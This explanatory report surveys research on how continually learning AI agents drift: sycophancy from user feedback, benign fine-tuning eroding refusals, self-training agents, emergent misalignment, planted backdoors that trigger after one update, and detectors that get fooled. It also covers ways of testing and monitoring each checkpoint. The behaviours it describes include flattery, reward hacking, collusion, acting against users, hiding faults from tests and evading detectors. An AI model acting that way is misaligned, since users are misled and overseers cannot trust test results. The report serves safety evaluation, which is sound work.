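OpenAI launched the update after its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

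According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on preferences increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among the model's highest-rated answers than among its answers in general. For example, if a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 30% of all its answers but in 60% of its highest-rated ones, training that favours the highest-rated answers pushes the rate above 30%.

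In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart reaction, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

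| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts therefore said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

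Users also seldom give heart reactions to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but the safety score still fell in both versions. A company that trains on user reactions can therefore weaken its model's refusals even if no user asks for that.

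### Safety training that wears away

Refusals can weaken even if the reward has nothing to do with them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests. The same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

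Random examples and those whose gradients conflicted least with safety training did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most, so a filter that looks for suspicious examples would help little.

Guo and colleagues traced the failure through the model's layers. After fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase typical of refusals halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. This suggests that the model could still detect harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turned that signal into a refusal. Later training on something else can therefore undo safety training, just as it can undo approximate unlearning.

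*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations researchers have proposed. Safety training may affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. The original training also used far more data, which may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations are compatible, and none requires harmful data.

Adapters reduce the effect but don't prevent it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on school maths problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early collapse, but that its protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew, as it would in an agent that learns continuously.

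These experiments trained models on example answers. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that improve through their own attempts at tasks, which is closer to learning from use. In one such system, Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding problems, solves them and earns rewards when a program confirms the answers. The paper compared models before and after such self-training, and separately tested an agent that kept its weights fixed and wrote lessons into external memory.

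| System | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights | Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Absolute Zero, coding version | Weights | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Computer-use agent, 7 billion weights | Weights | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Coding agent, 480 billion weights | Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |

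The fall in the top row is 18 of 400 requests, which is weak evidence by itself. But all four Absolute Zero models became less safe on every safety test that Shao and colleagues gave them. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually, so no single update caused the decline. The computer-use agent avoided phishing websites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

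No users took part in the Absolute Zero experiments, and the models' low initial scores suggest that they started from versions without thorough safety training. The results therefore show that self-training on harmless tasks can reduce safety, but they don't give a rate for a commercial agent.

Changes in memory followed a different pattern. In a simulated customer service test, the agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and soon began to give refunds too freely. Telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat, raising the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. In related tests, misleading memories led models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act against the interests of users or companies. The models did not act this way without the memories.

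The best-known experiment on drift in agents also keeps the weights fixed. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems that they could solve by reasoning directly, for a deduction of 0.2 points, or by using a coding tool, for a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem that the model can solve without the tool, using it lowers the score by half a point.

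Researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use a tool appropriately, one with GRPO and one with DPO. The GRPO version used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems, but on only 17.2% when its context included a record of five easy problems. Adding the record lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2% and the DPO version's from 62.4% to 49.0%. The accuracy of the model without either kind of training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, leaving it higher than both trained versions. The agents had learned a lesson that was correct for easy problems and applied it to hard ones.

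In a second test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them did. When four were enough, GRPO training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again as the agents saw the results of earlier rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged further collusion.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback. These agents completed more tasks than unchanged agents in all but one comparison, but had safety failures in every comparison. Das and colleagues searched for task sequences that would produce failures and kept only safety tests that the unchanged agent passed, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

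In all these tests with fixed weights, clearing the history or restoring the old files would bring back the original behaviour. This stops working if the company later trains on the sessions, because the training data then includes the shortcuts an agent picked up in its context.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one kind of task can also change behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a product. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward that OpenAI used to train it unintentionally gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, mentions of goblins increased in responses given with the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion in responses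 given without them.

Later training strengthened the habit because some of the model's own outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which it had begun training before it found the cause of the habit. The habit therefore continued in GPT-5.5, even though that model never had the Nerdy personality. The faulty reward came from OpenAI, not from user ratings, but a quirk that users like could spread in the same way.

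Emergent misalignment is a more worrying form of the same effect. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) summarizes the original finding that models fine-tuned only to write insecure code expressed hostility towards humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. The main explanation is that harmful answers on different subjects share a few directions in the model's internal signals, so an update that strengthens one of these directions for code also strengthens it for every other subject.

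Gulati and Raval tested this on Gemma3-4B, a model that reads text and images. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers about photos of faces, then asked it ordinary questions, some about other pictures and some in text alone. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average rose from about 1 to 71 on questions with pictures and to 41 on text-only questions. With the smallest adapter, the average was 39 with pictures and 1 with text alone, so a text-only test would have missed the problem.

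They scored each question by the worst of three answers, which makes typical behaviour look worse than it is. They report a score of 39 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. That score and its margin of error match those for the smallest adapter to two decimal places, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake. Further training on harmless answers and directly adjusting the model's internal signals each removed much, but not all, of the misalignment.

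These experiments used deliberately harmful data in far higher concentrations than a normal service would collect. In an agent like Composer, a change in values would more plausibly start with reward hacking. Gulati and Raval cite earlier research in which models that learned to game rewards on seemingly harmless tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Cursor corrected the tricks it found and has not reported that they led to other misbehavior.

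Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through text that doesn't mention the trait. A simple calculation explains how this can happen between two models with the same starting weights. Suppose earlier training changed the first model's weights by a small amount d, which gave it the trait. Its outputs then differ from the second model's by about J d, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the second model trains to match those outputs with a squared-error loss, its weights move in the direction Jᵀ J d, and

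d · (Jᵀ J d) = |J d|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from d, and it points partly towards d whenever the two models' outputs differ, whatever the text is about. The trait may still not appear if the movement is too small. This mechanism also can't be the whole explanation, since the trait in Draganov and colleagues' poisoning experiments passed between different models.

A short reinforcement learning loop is less prone to this effect because the model trains on text its current weights produced, so d is close to zero. The risk is greater when a company retrains on months of conversations written by older versions or other models. If one of those versions had drifted, filtering out every visible sign of the drift might not prevent the new model from learning it.

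### Reflection and spread between instances

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes two more speculative ways values could change. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. The developer loses this control once the agent is released, because it then learns from whatever its work happens to reward. The post compares the agent to employees who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

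In one of the two possibilities, an agent reasons about its goals and settles on a different set. The post predicts this will happen when goals conflict, for example when being honest would make the agent less helpful, or when the agent faces a situation its developers gave no guidance for. Some developers also encourage this reasoning. In its published principles for its model Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its values and endorse them. An agent might replace many separate rules with one simpler principle, much as some philosophers move from everyday morality to maximizing welfare. The new principle could be an improvement, or it could justify actions that nearly everyone would reject.

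In an ordinary chat, such conclusions are lost when the session ends. An agent that keeps learning could store them in its memory or its weights. But according to the post, several other researchers disagree about whether reflection would cause this kind of change. The post includes no experiment in which an agent revised its main goals and kept the new ones.

Values could also spread between instances, the separate running copies of one model. Copies that share a memory or receive the same weight updates could pick up each other's conclusions. Values that favour gaining influence might spread most easily, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on. In the closest real cases, the spread has been indirect, with some chatbot personas leading users to post prompts online that recreate the same persona in other chats.

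In a service with shared weights, one copy's unusual conclusion can spread without such a motive, because every copy receives the next checkpoint. Large batches make this less likely, since the conclusion would have to appear in many sessions or users would have to reward it consistently.

### What could keep behaviour stable

The most common safeguard limits how far training can move the model from a reference version. The program maximizes

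average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

If a flattering answer earns 0.1 more than an honest one and β is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

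If a continuous loop always uses the previous checkpoint as the reference, each update can multiply the odds by 2.7 again, so ten updates can make them 22,000 times as high. Using one fixed, thoroughly tested model as the reference limits the total increase to a factor of 2.7, however many updates follow. The same limit applies to useful learning, so the company would have to test a newer model thoroughly from time to time and make it the reference.

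A limit on the average KL can also miss changes in rare situations. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a harmful request, and the model goes from refusing 99% of these to refusing 1%. That adds only about 0.0005 to the average KL, so the penalty would barely increase. Meta's researchers used a KL penalty, and their model still learned to say goodbye too often.

Developers can cover rare cases by including harmful requests paired with proper refusals in every update. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, which fits their finding that the model could still recognize harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had less success: safety training after self-training raised their model's safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe answers lost. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead selects training examples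 by their gradients. *RefusalGuard* restricts updates to protect the internal signals that lead to refusals, and it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA training on the maths problems. Months of learning from live use would be a much harder test for any of these methods.

The LessWrong post suggests adding a small amount of character training, which reinforces a model's intended personality and principles, before each daily release. This could address refusals as well as general tendencies such as flattery, but the proposal is untested.

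Continued learning can also correct faults that a frozen model would keep, but only once someone notices them. Cursor stopped both of Composer's tricks by changing the reward and continuing to train. According to the LessWrong post, continued learning should also allow faster correction when an agent misbehaves in a new situation, but a good method for learning skills may not be a good method for learning values.

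Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine the argument that repeated changes to an agent's goals should eventually produce a misaligned goal that the developer's tests don't catch, because far more possible goals are misaligned than aligned. They point out that hidden misalignment is also a very specific state, and that it isn't clear why random changes would lead to it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, produced mostly benign reasoning. They judge that the drift hypothesis is probably false for current agents but may describe more capable ones better.

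Their simulation of 10,000 agents gives some support to the optimistic side. Each agent has its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and the developer replaces the agents it catches with new ones that share the traits of those still in use. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, so the share of aligned agents falls more and more slowly. The result depends on how many agents are stable at the start, and misaligned agents that escape detection are never replaced.

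A second simulation models training against a detector, such as a program that estimates whether a model is lying. Each correction makes the simulated model more aligned but the detector a little less reliable, so misalignment builds up while the scores stay good. Clymer and colleagues note that fooling the detector might cause a real model to lose some of its other abilities, which would slow this buildup. A company can reduce the risk by leaving some of its measurements out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to release a checkpoint.

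## Testing an agent whose weights keep changing

A release test describes only the checkpoint tested, and a few hours later users may be working with another one.

### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) begins by describing how a company usually trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. Freezing makes the test meaningful because people use the same weights that the evaluators tested. If the agent learns from use, its weights keep changing after the test, so users get a series of versions that the evaluators didn't test.

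The essay imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. It picks up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It learns to give in when people object to a refusal, because many who object have a legitimate purpose. It may also learn to recognize the style of formal tests and behave more carefully during them. These changes don't require an attacker, and they could make the original test results outdated. The essay reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly this could happen.

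Cursor's loop is more orderly than CodeBot's because the weights stay fixed between releases, and Jackson and colleagues test each checkpoint before release. Evidence that takes longer to gather, such as an expert's attempts to make the model misbehave or an outside body's approval, still goes out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this loss of certification the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. If an outside institute needed six weeks to assess a model that changes every five hours, its report would describe a checkpoint about 200 versions old.

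An old report would still be useful if a small update could cause only a small change in behaviour.

### Two models that answer alike and learn differently

Bakman and colleagues prove that one small update can change a model's behaviour drastically, and that no amount of querying beforehand can rule this out. They start with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give to it. A model is aligned before an update if it gives none of these answers. It is robustly aligned for a particular set of update data if it still gives none of them after one gradient step on those data, whatever the size of the step. Real updates take many steps, so this is a weak requirement.

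The proof treats the end of a network as two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, so that the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix A and replace W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹. The output becomes

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The two models give the same output for every input, so a tester cannot distinguish them by querying them. But each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, so the next training step changes the two models differently.

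A made-up example with two hidden units shows the effect. Each model complies with a request if its score is above zero and refuses if it is below. The second model is a copy of the first, with the first unit's incoming weights multiplied by 4 and its output weight divided by 4, which leaves the output weight unchanged because it is 0. Both models then take one training step to move the score for a maths question from 1 towards 2, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss.

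| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Unit signals for the maths question | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Unit signals for a harmful request | 1 and −1 | 4 and −1 |
| Output weights before the step | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Score for the maths question before | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the harmful request before | −1 | −1 |
| Output weights after the step | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.4 and 1.1 |
| Score for the maths question after | 1.31 | 2.81 |
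| Score for the harmful request after | −1 | 0.5 |

The step adds 0.1 times each unit's signal to that unit's output weight. For the harmful request, the original model then computes 0.1 × 1 − 1.1 × 1 = −1 and still refuses. The rescaled model computes 0.4 × 4 − 1.1 × 1 = 0.5 and complies, although the update contained only a maths question. (For the maths question, the step also raises the second unit's signal to 1.1 in both models.)

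Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that a training step on given data produces a given forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units. The proof concerns people who can only query the model. Someone with the weights could spot the 4s in this example, or run the training step and look at the result.

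### Experiments with deliberately fragile models

To test this on language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to minimize

loss on good answers now + loss on bad answers after one simulated step on harmless data

The harmless data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The bad answers were unsafe responses to harmful requests, lies in response to trivia questions, and, in the privacy case, facts about TOFU's invented authors. The privacy training also pushed the model to withhold those facts before the update. The table gives results before and after one real update step on the same 32 examples.

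| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one on this test of harmful requests, so a company choosing between them might have picked the wrong model. The privacy result matters most for weights as a data store, because the fragile models had stored every private fact in the test but revealed none of them when questioned until after the update.

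Alpaca examples other than the original 32 also triggered the fault, and examples from a similar collection, Dolly, mostly did. The fault persisted after 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, when the fragile Llama gave safe answers to only 18.5% of the harmful requests. However, the method failed to hide the fault when the step size was ten times smaller. Models trained that way already gave many unsafe answers before the update, and the update barely changed them.

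Bakman and colleagues also measured how much can be hidden in a model. They trained LoRA adapters of different sizes to produce random strings with high probability after an update and low probability before it. The number of strings grew roughly in line with the adapter's rank, which ranged from 2 to 16.

Researchers had trained all of these models to be fragile. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary models in the table changed little. The experiments therefore show that a clean test result cannot rule out the fault, but they do not estimate how often it occurs. Unlike in the proof, the fragile models were not exact copies of the ordinary ones, so a broad enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any known benchmark to the training.

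Milder fragility occurs without an attacker. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 harmless examples was enough to break refusals. Fragility that an attacker plants deliberately mainly threatens companies that build their agents on somebody else's open weights. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack in which a published model turns malicious once its users fine-tune it on ordinary data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this attack was tested only on models of at most 3 billion weights, and that it weakened when the users' task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

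### Rehearsing updates

A company that holds the weights can copy a checkpoint, train the copy on data similar to what it expects in deployment, and test the result. This can reveal hidden faults, as well as whether further training easily weakens refusals or restores unlearned data. Each trial requires a short training run and another round of tests.

Rehearsing an update works only if the rehearsal resembles the real update. When Bakman and colleagues updated the fragile Llama on school maths problems instead of general instructions, it still gave safe answers to 92.3% of the harmful requests and revealed no private facts. A company that rehearsed with maths problems would have missed the fault. Recent user sessions are a better choice, but they can't represent customers who haven't signed up yet. Reinforcement learning is also hard to rehearse, because after the first simulated step, nobody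 knows how users would have reacted to the changed model.

Researchers have tried such tests, mostly with hostile updates. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested 8 unlearning methods and 9 safety-trained models against 11 attacks, some of which changed the model's weights or internal signals. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with that of held-out prompt attacks, so a rehearsal may also reveal weaknesses to prompts nobody has tried. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a toolkit for harmless and hostile fine-tuning. It cites a finding that defences reported to withstand thousands of steps of hostile training lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

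In a training loop like Cursor's, a company can treat the next real update as a trial run, as long as it tests the new checkpoint before anyone uses it. Separate trial updates are most useful when a company adopts a new base model, wants to see the effects of many updates in advance, or gives customers weights that they will train themselves.

### What a test of each checkpoint can detect

Testing every checkpoint catches faults that appear in its answers, if they are large enough. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculated the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. The test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't need. The smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and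 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Another test, with 35 harmful requests, could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions helps more than improving the grader. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) provides 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmful, for testing models after updates. By the same rule, the 5,000 harmful prompts would be enough to detect a change of 1 to 2 points. However, one-line prompts are very different from an agent's real work, and *SafeTune* (2026) warns that any single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary of safety.

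Frequent releases make the statistics harder. If refusals fell by 0.1 percentage points per update, a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints would miss the change, but after 144 updates, or 30 days, the rate would be 14 points lower. The company therefore also has to compare each checkpoint with a fixed, older one. More releases also produce more false alarms, because a test at the usual 5% level flags one in 20 unchanged checkpoints. With a release every five hours, that is about 88 false alarms a year for each trait.

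*RADE* (2026) suggests first measuring the share of test requests on which two successive versions give different types of response, such as answering, declining or referring the request to a person. The tester can then inspect those requests, since a change may be an improvement. This check misses answers that become wrong or flattering, because the type of response hasn't changed. *RADE* also recommends two sets of questions, one that stays the same and one that is new each time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the final test should not rely on the scores used to select the update. Otherwise the company keeps choosing checkpoints that do well on the questions used for selection. The grader must also stay the same. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on a guard model,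 which screens text for harm, from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Kaplan's most important finding is that harmful drift can be hard to detect when a model reasons before answering. He fine-tuned one version of Qwen on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and another only on correct advice. The two did equally well on the self-interest questions when they reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the version trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned. Companies often shorten reasoning to save money, so they need to test both settings. Kaplan deliberately caused this drift in small models, and a live update would rarely contain so much bad advice.

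Some faults, such as the flattery in a GPT-4o update, take human judgment to notice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when it can't measure them precisely, and in some cases it plans to add a trial phase that users can opt into. A five-hour update cycle leaves little time for human review or a user trial. A company could give frequent updates to a small group and have experts review a weekly version for everyone else, but most users would then get improvements later.

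### Reading the model's internal signals

Kaplan also measured the fine-tuned Qwen's internal signals, which shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even where its reasoned answers did not. The method comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues' *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they compared the model's internal signals when it was told to show the trait with those when it was told to do the opposite. The average difference gives a direction for that trait. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average signal had moved along each direction. A program then used these seven numbers to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers.

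A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. After calibration, each check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any answers. Calibration requires trial fine-tuning runs, including some that make the model misbehave, and a full set of behavioural tests on those runs.

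In 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised the alarm four times before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 times at the same checkpoint, and four times later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had hoped that such monitoring would reveal damage before it affected behaviour, but on these results it works better as a quick filter for deciding when to run the full tests.

The results may not carry over to Composer. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on adapters, and it missed over 21% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights, as Cursor's training does. They did not test reinforcement learning or deliberately hidden faults. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. Its seven directions measure traits, so it would not detect a memorized phone number. Cursor still needs canaries in each checkpoint to detect memorized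 data.

### Limiting the distance from a tested model

The Oxford essay also proposes a drift bound, a set limit on how far the weights can move from those of the tested model before new tests are required. The bound is based on an idea mentioned in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, that well-behaved models lie in a "safe basin" of weights and training can push them out of it.

The size of a weight change is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the new weights are safe. Nghiem and colleagues missed half of the dangerous checkpoints when they used only this measure, and Bakman and colleagues' fragile models failed after a single step. A limit on weight change is useful only with evidence that every set of weights within it behaves well.

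*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates such a region. The method gives each weight an interval and verifies that a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task, holds for every combination of weights within the intervals. After an update, the program moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest edge. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so it also rules out hair-trigger faults that would violate the requirement. Checking the region takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

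The guarantee needs a safety margin because the requirement is checked on a sample of questions. With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points of accuracy.

So far, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have tried this on small image networks, on the last layer of a larger one, and on classifiers that detect hate speech or judge the tone of reviews. The calculated bounds loosen as a network gets deeper, which can leave its early layers almost frozen. Nobody has yet shown that a useful region exists for an agent that writes code. A requirement such as "don't flatter the user" is also hard to state as a formula.

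The essay also suggests keeping the model's safety behaviour in a stable part, separate from the part that learns. An adapter can store what the model learns in a separate file, but it can still change how the combined model responds to any request, so the safety behaviour isn't isolated. *SafeTune* cites evidence that updates for safety and updates for ability can't be cleanly separated.

### Logs, old checkpoints and deleted data

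Logs and archived checkpoints help a company trace and undo faults, though they don't detect them. Suppose a fault turns up that was absent 144 versions ago. If it has persisted since it first appeared, the company can test the middle version, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finding the first faulty checkpoint in at most eight tests. The log then shows which sessions went into the update that produced it. Each batch contains billions of tokens, so this narrows the search but doesn't identify the session responsible.

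The log can be small, as Abdullah X's was, but checkpoints take more space. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving a release every five hours for a year would take 28 terabytes, which a large company can easily afford. *Enmo Safety* (2026) keeps a snapshot and a permanent record of every update and can restore any earlier version exactly, but it updates text rules outside the model rather than its weights.

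Restoring an old checkpoint is a proven remedy. OpenAI used it to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, after changing the model's system prompt as a stopgap. The rollback took a day, during which a company releasing versions as often as Cursor would normally have released four or five more. When a model drifts gradually, no version is clearly the last good one.

These safeguards conflict with deletion. If Anna asks a company to delete her data after 30 days of use, up to 144 archived checkpoints may hold traces of that data. Replay requires the text of her sessions, and the log has to link those sessions to her so that the company can find them. Erasing all of this makes it harder to investigate a fault that her sessions helped cause, but keeping it leaves the company with data she asked it to delete and with the successive checkpoints that an attacker would compare.

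A fixed retention period is a possible compromise. The company could delete checkpoints and session texts after 30 days, and keep the test results and a log without names. It could still show a regulator how refusal rates had changed over a year, but it could not run new tests on the deleted versions. This would make it harder to investigate faults nobody had thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery.
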